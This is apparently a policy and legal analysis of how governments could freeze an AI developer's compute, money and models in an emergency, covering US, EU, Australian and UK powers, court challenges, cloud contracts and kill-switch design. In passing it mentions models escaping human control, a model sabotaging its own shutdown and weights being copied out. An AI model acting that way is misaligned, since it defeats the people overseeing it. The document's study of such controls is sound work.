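The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS now says that some of this remote access has needed a licence since 2023.

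The rule would not help against an American AI company, or against any company's use of data centres inside the United States. It covers exports, and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese developer could apparently still rent machines in Ohio without triggering it. Sanctions would be a better way to stop that in an emergency, since a Chinese developer easily meets IEEPA's requirement for a foreign interest.

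### A judge could cover everything

A federal judge can issue one temporary restraining order that covers money, machines and customers' access. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can do this without hearing from the company if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the company can be heard. The lawyer asking for the order must explain in writing any efforts to notify the company and why the judge should not require notice.

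The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same period for a good reason, or for longer if the company agrees. After that, the government needs a preliminary injunction, which the company must have a chance to oppose. The company can also ask the judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows it.

The order binds the company, its staff and anyone working actively with them who has actual notice of it. A cloud provider that knowingly helped the company continue a banned training run could therefore be in contempt of court. The government could avoid an argument about whether ordinary hosting counts as help by naming the provider in the lawsuit or asking the judge for an order addressed to it.

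The main obstacle is that a judge can order a freeze only in a case based on a legal claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission could ask for one in the DEBT Box case because it was suing over alleged securities fraud. No federal law makes it illegal merely to train a model that officials consider too dangerous. If an AI company had deceived its customers about safety, the Federal Trade Commission could sue and ask for a restraining order, but the order would have to relate to the deception. A company that had been honest about a dangerous model would be harder to stop this way.

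### Two powers that nobody has tried

The Defense Production Act lets the President put defence needs first in the civilian economy. Officials can require a company to accept a government order and complete it before its other work. They can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

A President could try to use these powers to take compute away from an AI company. The government might place a priority order for all the accelerators in a data centre, perhaps to test the dangerous model's effects on the power grid, and the cloud provider would have to fill that order before serving the AI company. The act protects providers that obey from claims for damages. But it is meant to get things produced and delivered, and a court might not accept an order whose real purpose was to leave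 machines idle. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would have to check that the provisions they wanted were still in force.

In a 2023 executive order, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report on large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Demanding information is a much smaller step than taking a company's machines, so the order gives little indication of how a court would treat a freeze.

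Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President a more drastic power: to close any "facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a war or threat of war that involves the United States. Congress wrote this with telephone and telegraph networks in mind. The phrase might cover the fibre-optic cables into a data centre, but it is less clear that it covers the accelerators inside. Cutting the cables would stop the site from serving the public, but a training run that used only local data could continue.

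A dangerous product from an American company also isn't a war. A President might find that a threat of war exists if a foreign state had stolen the model and was using it to attack the country, but by then closing the original developer's data centre might achieve very little.

### State laws require reports

The new state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, do not give officials the power to order a freeze. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports might give officials the warning they need for a freeze.

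New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Neither appears to let an agency stop a training run or close a data centre. State officials could ask a court for an order under another law, but they would need a suitable legal claim, as federal officials do.

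### Europe, Australia and the UK

The European Commission has the clearest power to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also ask for safety measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

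If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases the Commission can shorten or skip this period, but it must hear the provider afterwards.

A withdrawal would remove the model from the EU market but would not stop its use elsewhere. It also would not stop training, even in a European data centre, because the power covers only the supply of the model. The Commission would direct its order at the provider, so it would have to rely on fines if the provider refused.

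Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 comes closer to giving the government power over the machines. The home affairs minister can authorise a senior official to order an infrastructure company to do or stop doing something. The order must respond to an incident that affects critical infrastructure and threatens Australia's stability, defence or national security. The company must also be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and other regulatory systems must be inadequate. In a cyberattack, the government can also have the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, intervene directly in the company's systems. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

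The law covers companies that store and process data, so an official could plausibly order a data centre to stop hosting a model that was attacking hospitals. The law would be much harder to use before an attack, because a training run that has not yet harmed anyone is not obviously an incident affecting infrastructure, even if officials have good reason to fear the finished model. The minister normally has to consult the company first, but can skip this if the delay would make the order ineffective.

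The UK has a broader power that no government has used. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to deal with an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can ban activities and requisition property, so they could presumably close a data centre or freeze a bank account. Ministers must believe that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them.

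The Treasury could make another freezing order like the one against Landsbanki, but it would cover only money. The threat must come from a foreign government or someone living abroad, so the order would be easier to use against an American developer than a British one.

The UK government also introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. In its original form, the bill would regulate large data centres and let a minister give them directions to protect national security. The directions would have to concern threats to network and information systems. They might cover a model hacking out of a data centre, but probably not a securely run data centre training a dangerous model. Canada's Emergencies Act allowed the government to freeze protesters' accounts, but courts later found the emergency declaration behind the freeze unlawful.

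### Could a cloud provider just use its contract?

A provider's contract with the customer lets it suspend or close the account in certain cases, so it does not always need a law to do so. The three largest providers' standard terms differ on whether a government request would be enough grounds.

- **Amazon's** customer agreement lets the company terminate an account to comply with the law or with a government request, so a request alone would be enough. Its separate suspension clause covers customers who create a security risk or expose Amazon or others to liability.
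- **Google Cloud's** terms allow immediate suspension if Google reasonably believes that the law requires it. A request with no legal force would not meet that test, though Google can also suspend a customer who endangers its services or other customers.
- **Microsoft's** terms allow suspension for reasons such as unpaid bills and breaches of its acceptable-use policy. They also let Microsoft withdraw a service where government requirements make it difficult to offer. That clause fits a binding order better than an informal request.

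Amazon's terms are the most useful to a government that needs to act quickly, but they provide for termination, which is more drastic than suspension and can start the process that leads to deletion. A regulator who wants to keep the model for investigators should ask Amazon to suspend the account under its suspension clause instead. Amazon could do that without an official order if it concluded that the model was a security risk to other people.

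These clauses let a provider act but do not require it to. On the Friday evening, a provider's lawyers would have to weigh the danger officials describe against the loss of a customer worth billions of dollars a year. They might also worry that the customer would sue if the danger turned out not to be real. A binding order would make that decision easier, especially under a law like IEEPA that protects companies from lawsuits when they comply.

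The standard terms may not apply, because a developer that rents hundreds of thousands of accelerators usually negotiates its own contract. After the events of June 2026, its lawyers have good reason to limit when the provider can cut it off. They might insist on a written legal order, advance notice, or suspension of only the affected machines. A regulator who plans to rely on the provider's contractual rights would need to read the contract before an emergency.

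## How could a company or its customers stop a freeze in court?

A court is unlikely to stop a well-planned freeze before it takes effect, because the company usually learns of the freeze only when it happens. Judges can make the government explain the freeze afterwards and can eventually order a release. But in the two closest American cases, courts ruled that the Treasury had frozen charities' assets unconstitutionally, and neither ruling released the money.

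### Two charities that won and stayed frozen

KindHearts was a humanitarian charity in Toledo, Ohio. On 19 February 2006 OFAC froze its assets, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while investigating suspected links to Hamas. Officials had warrants that day to search the charity's office and its president's home, but none for the freeze. The sanctions law, IEEPA, did not require one.

OFAC's notice listed legal criteria that KindHearts might meet, but not what the charity had done to meet them. The charity's lawyer replied in April, and OFAC took more than a year to acknowledge the letter. It then sent 35 documents as evidence, 20 of which did not mention KindHearts. OFAC "misplaced" the 1,369 pages of evidence that the charity sent in response.

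KindHearts sued in October 2008. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), Judge James Carr found that OFAC had breached two parts of the US Constitution:

- **The Fourth Amendment** forbids unreasonable seizures. The government argued that a freeze is not a seizure because the owner keeps title. Carr replied that interfering with possession is enough. Courts had treated holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes as a seizure, so freezing everything a charity owned was clearly one too. OFAC therefore needed probable cause (reasonable grounds for its suspicion) and normally a warrant.
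- **The Fifth Amendment** guarantees due process. OFAC did not have to warn KindHearts in advance, but it did have to explain the freeze afterwards and give the charity a real chance to respond.

KindHearts still did not get its money. A second ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2010), left the freeze in place and let the government try to show that it had had probable cause in 2006. Carr worried that returning the money would be inappropriate if the suspicion had been sound. The two sides filed a settlement in November 2011, almost six years after the freeze, according to the ACLU's *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner et al*. The Treasury paid the charity's legal fees, and KindHearts could pay its debts and give what was left to approved charities, as the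 Charity & Security Network describes.

The second charity, the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, took its case to a federal appeals court. OFAC froze its assets in February 2004 and gave no reasons for seven months. OFAC specifically requested only one item, a copy of a Koran the charity had distributed. The charity had to guess what it was accused of, and some of its guesses were wrong.

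In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant and given a timely statement of its reasons. OFAC could rely on classified evidence, but where possible it had to provide an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the material.

The charity again gained little, because the court decided that better notice would not have changed OFAC's decision and that the due process errors were therefore harmless. It left a lower court to decide what relief, if any, the charity should get for the missing warrant. The Ninth Circuit also put the burden on the charity to prove that such an error mattered, whereas Carr had required the government to prove that it didn't.

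### Would these rulings protect compute?

The Ninth Circuit's decision matters most for AI companies because it binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. Carr's rulings bind no other court, and trial judges in Washington, DC, had earlier held that a freeze is not a seizure. Canada's appeal court reasoned similarly about the protesters' accounts. A company with a choice of courts would therefore probably sue in California.

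Neither charity rented a data centre, so a judge in an AI company's case would first have to decide what the government had seized. A company that leases a whole site has a fairly strong claim to possess the machines, but one that rents machines by the hour may have only a contractual right to a service. The second company would have a better argument about its trained models and checkpoints, which it owns wherever they are stored. A suspension that locks the company out of them interferes with possession much as freezing a bank account does.

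Even if the freeze is a seizure, a warrant requirement might not delay it. The Ninth Circuit said that in an emergency OFAC could freeze assets first, to stop the owner moving them, and get a warrant afterwards. Carr also accepted that a true emergency could justify freezing first, but he found none in KindHearts' case. OFAC had investigated the charity beforehand and had no evidence that it was about to move its money unlawfully.

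An AI emergency might fit the exception better. Danger to other people is a recognised ground for acting without a warrant, and officials could invoke it if they thought a model was about to help with an attack. Their argument would be weaker if they had known about the danger for weeks. Commerce acted on Fable 5 less than a day after Amazon's warning, so a judge might well have accepted that there was no time for a warrant.

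*Illinois v. McArthur*, which Carr discussed, offers a possible model. Police kept a man out of his home for two hours while they asked a judge for a search warrant, and the Supreme Court approved because the restriction was brief and a judge reviewed it promptly. A regulator could stop a training run on Friday night and go to a judge on Saturday morning, but the judge would ask what the regulator had probable cause to believe. In the charities' cases, the answer came from a presidential order that set out who could be designated, and no comparable order covers dangerous AI training.

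The Ninth Circuit's ruling covered a US organisation that OFAC had designated. The judges expressly did not decide whether the same rule applies when the President names the target in an executive order. A President would probably need a new order to freeze an American AI company's assets, and if that order named the company, the government could argue that the warrant rule did not apply.

IEEPA allows a freeze only if a foreigner has an interest in the property. KindHearts, a charity, argued that no foreigner had an interest in its property, but the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held that the charity met the requirement because its president was a foreign national. A court might treat a large company differently because its chief executive does not own its machines, but the government would probably cite this case against any AI company with foreign directors or executives.

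An export-control letter like the one in June 2026 is harder to challenge as a seizure, because it restricts a service and leaves the company with all its property. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the statute courts normally use to review agency decisions, so the company would have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. It could still demand reasons on due process grounds. The Ninth Circuit has observed that without reasons, "even simple factual errors may go uncorrected".

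#### Paying the lawyers

A company whose money is frozen needs permission to pay for its defence. For more than two years, OFAC did not let KindHearts pay lawyers from its own funds, and the charity's first lawyer resigned. OFAC later released $27,040 of the $46,000 that the next lawyers requested. Carr found that OFAC had applied its fee policy arbitrarily, but held that KindHearts had no constitutional right to spend blocked money on lawyers. A freeze on compute alone would not restrict an AI company's spending on lawyers.

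### When does a cloud provider act for the government?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and people acting as its agents, so a cloud provider that looks at a customer's data for its own reasons does not breach it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) examines when a provider's search would breach it.

US appeals courts use different tests for when a private searcher counts as a government agent. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. In the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, a private company can become an agent if the government compelled its action, or if it cooperated with the government or performed a public function.

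The best guide to whether a company counts as a government agent is a series of cases about images of child abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. Courts have therefore held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned its customers' files. Microsoft avoided being treated as one by explaining that the images could harm its reputation.

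By this reasoning, a provider could safely report a large training run that it already knew about. Lu thinks the government could also require reports of objective measurements, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. Customers have a weaker claim to privacy in these measurements because they already reveal them to the provider.

The provider would be much more likely to count as a government agent if a new law required it to read customers' code or training data to find dangerous models. The large providers do not appear to do this now, so they would struggle to show a business reason for starting. Many customers encrypt their data, and some use "confidential computing", which keeps the data hidden from the provider even while the machines process it. Lu argues that customers who take these steps can reasonably expect privacy. The government might then need a warrant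 before the provider could search.

A privacy claim matters mainly for a screened freeze. If providers can find the targets from hardware records, the claim probably won't delay the freeze. If they have to read customers' files, a court could block the search and leave the regulator without a list of accounts to freeze.

Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to look at material that a provider's software has flagged but no employee has seen. In the child-abuse cases, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required a warrant, while the Fifth and Sixth have allowed officials to look without one. The same question could arise if software flagged a training run and officials looked at the underlying data before any employee had checked it.

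Lu writes about searches, but similar tests would presumably apply to suspensions. If a provider suspends an AI company on its own, the company can sue only the provider, most likely for breach of contract. If the provider acts under a government order, the company can also bring a constitutional claim against the government. An informal phone call from an official falls between these cases, and the provider might be acting as the government's agent if its main purpose was to please the caller.

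### Free speech and compensation

The customers of a frozen company have one encouraging precedent. The Multicultural Association of Southern Oregon, which nobody accused of supporting terrorism, had organised events with Al Haramain, a blocked charity, and wanted to continue. A lower court dismissed its free-speech claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. According to the Charity & Security Network, the court ruled that the group could take part in joint communications with Al Haramain.

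An AI company's customer could argue that people use its model to get information and to write, so cutting off access restricts speech. The government would reply that it is stopping a dangerous product, regardless of what people say with it. In KindHearts' case, Carr noted that courts had generally found that a freeze leaves its target free to express its views. The customer's argument seems plausible against a ban on using a model but weak against an order to stop a training run. A company could make a stronger argument by showing that officials froze it to punish its public criticism, which is how Anthropic won its case in California.

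The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Courts have usually found that a freeze is not a taking, because the owner keeps title and the loss may be temporary. According to an earlier ruling in the Al Haramain case, a freeze becomes a taking only if the government appropriates the property for its own use or removes all its economic value. An AI company could still argue that a long freeze takes its leased machines, since it is paying for machines it cannot use. Its claim would be stronger if officials used the Defense Production Act to run their own work on those machines. Even if the company won, it would receive only money, probably years later.

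### Nayara: sanctioned in Europe, in court in Delhi

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India and more than 6,750 petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns almost half of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then cut off its email, Teams messaging and other services.

Reports differ on when the cut-off happened. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates it to Monday 28 July, but the Delhi High Court was already dealing with Nayara's lawsuit that day. Other reports put it about a week after the sanctions began, or sooner, which would have given Nayara more time to prepare its case.

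Nayara argued that Microsoft had acted only on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The company also said its licences were valid and Microsoft should have given notice. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that Nayara's staff meanwhile used email from the Indian company Rediff but could not reach their old messages and files.

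Microsoft restored the services at 10:00 on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing. Nayara's lawyers asked to continue with the main case, but the judge closed it because the services were back. The order, the Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd* (2025), left all the legal arguments open and allowed Nayara to sue again if necessary. It contains no ruling in Nayara's favour, although Nayara said it had won and WorldECR headlined its report *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). No court decided whether EU sanctions had required Microsoft to act or could excuse it in India.

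The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to restore the services, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If a US order cut off an AI company's machines in another country, the company's subsidiary there or a local customer could likewise ask a local judge to order the provider's local branch to restore service. The judge would have no general duty to enforce the US order. The provider might then have to disobey one country or the other, and part of the AI company's compute could stay on while the provider's lawyers decided which order to follow.

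### The provider between two lawsuits

A cloud provider could owe an AI company damages for wrongly cutting it off, but could face government penalties for ignoring a valid sanctions order. Under IEEPA, a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The damages could be much larger than the fine. Standard cloud contracts commonly cap what the provider owes at about a year's fees. If the contract that Anthropic and SpaceX expanded in May 2026 had such a cap, the cap would have been $15 billion. With that much at stake, the provider's lawyers might hesitate to comply with any order that a court could later find unlawful.

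Legal immunity lets a provider comply faster because its lawyers only need to confirm that the order is genuine and work out which accounts or machines it covers. But a provider that shut down far more than the order required might lose IEEPA's protection, which depends on good faith. A foreign court could also disregard an American immunity. Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider that risk if the Nayara case had arisen from a US order.

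#### Contracts that forbid suspension

Some customers try to prevent suspension through their contracts. Israel's government buys cloud services from Google and Amazon under a 2021 deal called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 The Guardian reported, citing leaked Israeli documents, that the deal bars the two companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

A large AI company could ask for a similar clause. This would make an informal request from officials almost useless, because the provider would breach the contract by agreeing. Officials would need a formal order first, which could delay them by hours or days. The clause would not normally excuse a provider from obeying a binding order from its own government, since courts do not enforce promises to break the law.

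### Which claims could delay a freeze?

A company could also ask a judge to suspend the order before anyone carries it out. Fable 5 stayed online for more than four and a half hours after the June directive arrived, which might have been enough time to reach a judge. Judge Carr acted on the day KindHearts sued, but he only stopped OFAC from taking the next step, formally designating the charity, and the freeze stayed in force.

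Few judges would want to keep a possibly dangerous model running overnight on the company's word. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic, even though it accepted that the label would probably harm the company. A company has a better chance if it can show that officials plainly lack the legal power to order the freeze, or that they misled a judge, as the SEC did in the DEBT Box case.

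| Claim | Could it delay the freeze? | What the company or customer could win |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had no warrant | Only if they had time to get one | A judge's review of the evidence, and perhaps release |
| Officials gave no reasons | No | Reasons and a chance to reply, usually while still frozen |
| The law does not allow the freeze | Yes, if a judge suspends the order in time | Release |
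| The provider searched private data for the government | Yes, if the freeze depends on that search | An end to the search, and perhaps release |
| The freeze restricts free speech | Possibly, for access to a model | Restored access |
| A foreign court orders the provider to continue | Yes, in that country | Restored service there |
| The contract forbids suspension | Yes, if officials have made only a request | Damages or restored service |
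| The government took property | No | Money |

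## What would have to be arranged beforehand?

In earlier freezes, people lost time over questions they could have settled in advance, such as whom to call, what the order covered, whom to exempt and how to end the freeze. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed partial answers since 2024, but nobody seems to have built a working system.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud providers four jobs: protecting the models on their machines, recording who uses large amounts of compute, checking what those customers do with it, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny some people boarding. A provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the customer proved it had told the government.

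The US government had begun to arrange for customer records. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough compute to train a leading model. The Commerce Department proposed rules for foreign customers in January 2024 but does not appear to have finished them, and President Trump revoked the order a year later. The remote-access rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea for foreign data centres.

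California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer using enough compute to train a leading model. Operators would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of whatever that customer was using to train or run models. Developers would have needed a similar ability before they began training.

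SB 1047 would have applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at the chip's 8-bit speed, so a data centre renting out 20,000 H100s would have been exempt from the duty. The bill would have required operators to be able to stop a customer, but it gave no official a quick way to order them to do so. The attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California passed SB 53 a year later without the shutdown duty or the customer checks.

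### What the newer proposals leave out

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments track compute, and that developers hold regular exercises and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain their systems. That leaves much of the work to developers, one of which may be the company the government needs to stop.

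The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that Congress has not passed, would give the government an emergency power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

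The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering a very expensive model to others. They would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to do any of these things. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would check.

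This is the most complete proposal so far, but it would not give the regulator on the Friday evening what it needs:

- The bill never mentions training, and it does not cover a company whose model only its own staff use.
- It gives DHS no power to make a cloud provider switch off a customer's machines, so everything depends on the company's obedience. The fine for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. Anthropic was spending three times that on compute in the second quarter of 2026.
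- DHS can act only after an incident has occurred, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a model sabotaging its own shutdown. The warning about Fable 5 would probably not have qualified.
- It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI incident was itself a testing scare, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). DHS could argue that a model that has broken out is no longer under test, but the company could argue the opposite.

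The bill also has no expiry date for orders, no compensation and no drills.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a broader law. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wants the government, among other things, to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Blocking a training run before it starts is easier than stopping it later, because no machines are running and nobody depends on the model yet. But officials would still need a way to stop the machines if a company broke the rule or a danger appeared halfway through an approved run.

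David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but firms making many small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. This is a fair objection to audits and licences that apply to everyone, but a weaker one to a shutdown system limited to the largest users of compute, because they would bear nearly all the cost.

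Any emergency power, including a freeze, needs limits on officials as well as on companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei's plan has nothing to ensure that the officials holding a kill switch behave well, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The worry is plausible, because a federal judge has already found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for public criticism.

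Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The government would also need a way to stop a company that ignored the ban.

### Finding the machines and reaching the people

A government could start with a confidential register of large compute holdings. For each site, it would list the owner, the operator, the companies using it, the number of accelerators and the backup power. Resellers would have to name their large customers. This would help the government find accounts held under other names, as in the Funnull case, and sites nobody has listed, as in the search for small data centres.

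SB 1047's threshold would miss many useful sites, while the remote-access rule's threshold of 758 H100s would cover far more companies. A few thousand accelerators might be a reasonable compromise. The register would go out of date quickly unless companies reported large changes within days. It would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs, so few people should be able to see all of it.

Every provider on the register should name at least two people who can carry out an order at any hour. A regulator who knows only a cloud provider's general support address could spend most of a Friday night trying to reach someone who can act. Keeping staff on call costs a large provider little, though it would be a burden for a small one. The authority has to test the phone numbers, because people change jobs.

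The people on call also need to know that an order is genuine, because forging one would be an easy way to take a rival offline. The authority could publish a digital key in advance and sign each order with the matching secret key, so that the provider's software can detect a forgery. The provider would then confirm the order by calling a number already on the register. Two officials should have to sign each order, so that a thief with one stolen key or an angry official acting alone can't freeze a company.

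A standard form might have saved time for Canada's banks in 2022 and for Anthropic in June. A good form would list account numbers, machines, actions and deadlines, which the provider could check against its own records. The agency and the providers would have to agree on the form beforehand and keep it up to date.

### Stopping less and keeping the evidence

Graded steps reduce the risk of freezing too much. The AI Kill Switch Act suggests slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it or shutting it down. For an AI company's compute, a sensible order might be:

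1. Stop anyone copying or deleting the model.
2. Stop the dangerous training run or model.
3. Stop the whole cluster.
4. Suspend the company's accounts.

Each step gives a hostile company time to react, so the authority must be free to skip some. It should also decide beforehand what evidence justifies each step, because officials will find it harder to agree during an emergency.

In some emergencies, these steps may not help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. If copies of a model are already running on machines around the world, freezing the developer's compute, accounts and money may take up time that officials should spend protecting hospitals and power grids from attack.

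A freeze also has to preserve the company's data. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to preserve its weights, but the company may have something to hide, so the order should also require the cloud provider to turn off automatic deletion, copy the storage and block everyone from erasing it. The provider can do this without reading the files. Storage costs money, and somebody could still steal a preserved model.

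#### Hospitals, cyber defenders and safety testers

Shutting down a model also affects people who rely on it. SB 1047 called for developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act calls for DHS to do the same. The Kill Switch Act also suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. For most hospitals, this would be better than an exemption because the dangerous model could be taken offline completely. Anthropic did something similar in June, when its error message pointed Fable 5 users to an older model.

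Whether an exemption is safe depends on the danger. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, a trusted hospital or security team can probably keep using it. If the model itself is breaking into other systems, nobody should have normal access to it. Cyber defenders might still need one of the company's older models to respond to the attack, so an order should not cut off everything the company sells.

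Safety testers need different treatment, because they have to examine the dangerous model itself. They could get a copy of it on a few machines with no outside connection.

The authority has to draw up these lists in advance. In June, Anthropic waited two weeks for permission to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted organisations. With a prepared list, many of them could have kept their access from the start. But every exempt account leaves a gap in the freeze, and thieves would have a good reason to steal its password.

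### How the freeze would end

An order should expire automatically, perhaps after 72 hours, unless a judge extends it. Officials then have to produce evidence or let the company restart. The June order had no such limit. A real danger could outlast a short limit, and a company might wait for the order to expire, but a judge can grant an extension in either case.

The company also needs a quick review by someone outside the agency that froze it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS has another five days to answer. If DHS doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

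A better arrangement would be a judge on call, helped by technical experts with security clearances, who hears both sides within 24 hours. Thai banks promised to release wrongly frozen accounts within four hours, but judging whether a model is dangerous is harder than checking a shopkeeper's transactions. The government would have to find experts who don't work for the company or its rivals, and pay them even if they go years without a case.

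Compensation would make a mistaken freeze less damaging. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate, a three-day freeze would leave about $180 million of compute idle, much of which the company might have to pay for anyway. The government could pay for the idle compute if the reviewer found no legal or factual basis for the order. Paying for lost profits too would be fairer to the company but might make officials too afraid to order a freeze.

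Cloud providers should get their costs back whatever the reviewer decides. They also need immunity from lawsuits for obeying a freeze order in good faith, as they have under US sanctions law.

### Drills with a stopwatch

In September 2026, Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A drill would be better evidence than a certificate because it could measure how long a provider takes to answer the phone, confirm the order, stop the machines, prove they have stopped and start them again.

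A useful drill would come without warning, at night or on a weekend, and would stop real machines, though it need not stop many. If accelerators rent for $3 an hour each, stopping 1,000 of them for four hours costs $12,000. A small drill would not show how a cluster of 50,000 behaves, so the provider could also practise a full shutdown before handing a new cluster to the customer.

The authority should look at the slowest result as well as the average, because one slow site can do most of the remaining computing, as in the earlier example of a company with 100,000 accelerators.

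Drills could also answer a criticism of Amodei's plan. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that testing and auditing would have any "teeth", since the major laboratories already test their models. If an audit included a timed shutdown, a company could clearly fail it by not shutting down in time.

### Where these aims conflict

Warning the company and checking the facts take time, and how much the delay matters depends on what the company or its model could do in the meantime. If officials spend an hour on the phone before stopping 100,000 accelerators, the company gets up to 100,000 extra accelerator-hours, which is little progress for a long training run. But an hour is long enough to copy a two-terabyte model, which takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

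The authority can get most of the benefit of both acting without warning and consulting the company if it blocks large outgoing transfers before calling. The block would keep the model's weights from being copied out, but customers would hardly notice it because the model's answers are tiny by comparison. An hour on the phone might then reveal that officials had misread a report. If the model is already attacking someone, though, officials should stop it before they call.

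Attackers could also target a shutdown channel. The most dangerous design would be one government button connected to every provider's control plane, since whoever stole access could switch off much of the industry. Chip-level disabling has a similar weakness. A safer design would have the government send a signed order and each provider's own staff carry it out. This might add ten or fifteen minutes, but it would give the staff a chance to notice if something is wrong.

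Officials could misuse the channel without stealing anything. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after every order, which would help reveal misuse. A rule that the judge must see the evidence officials had when they signed the order would also help, because they could not invent a better reason later.

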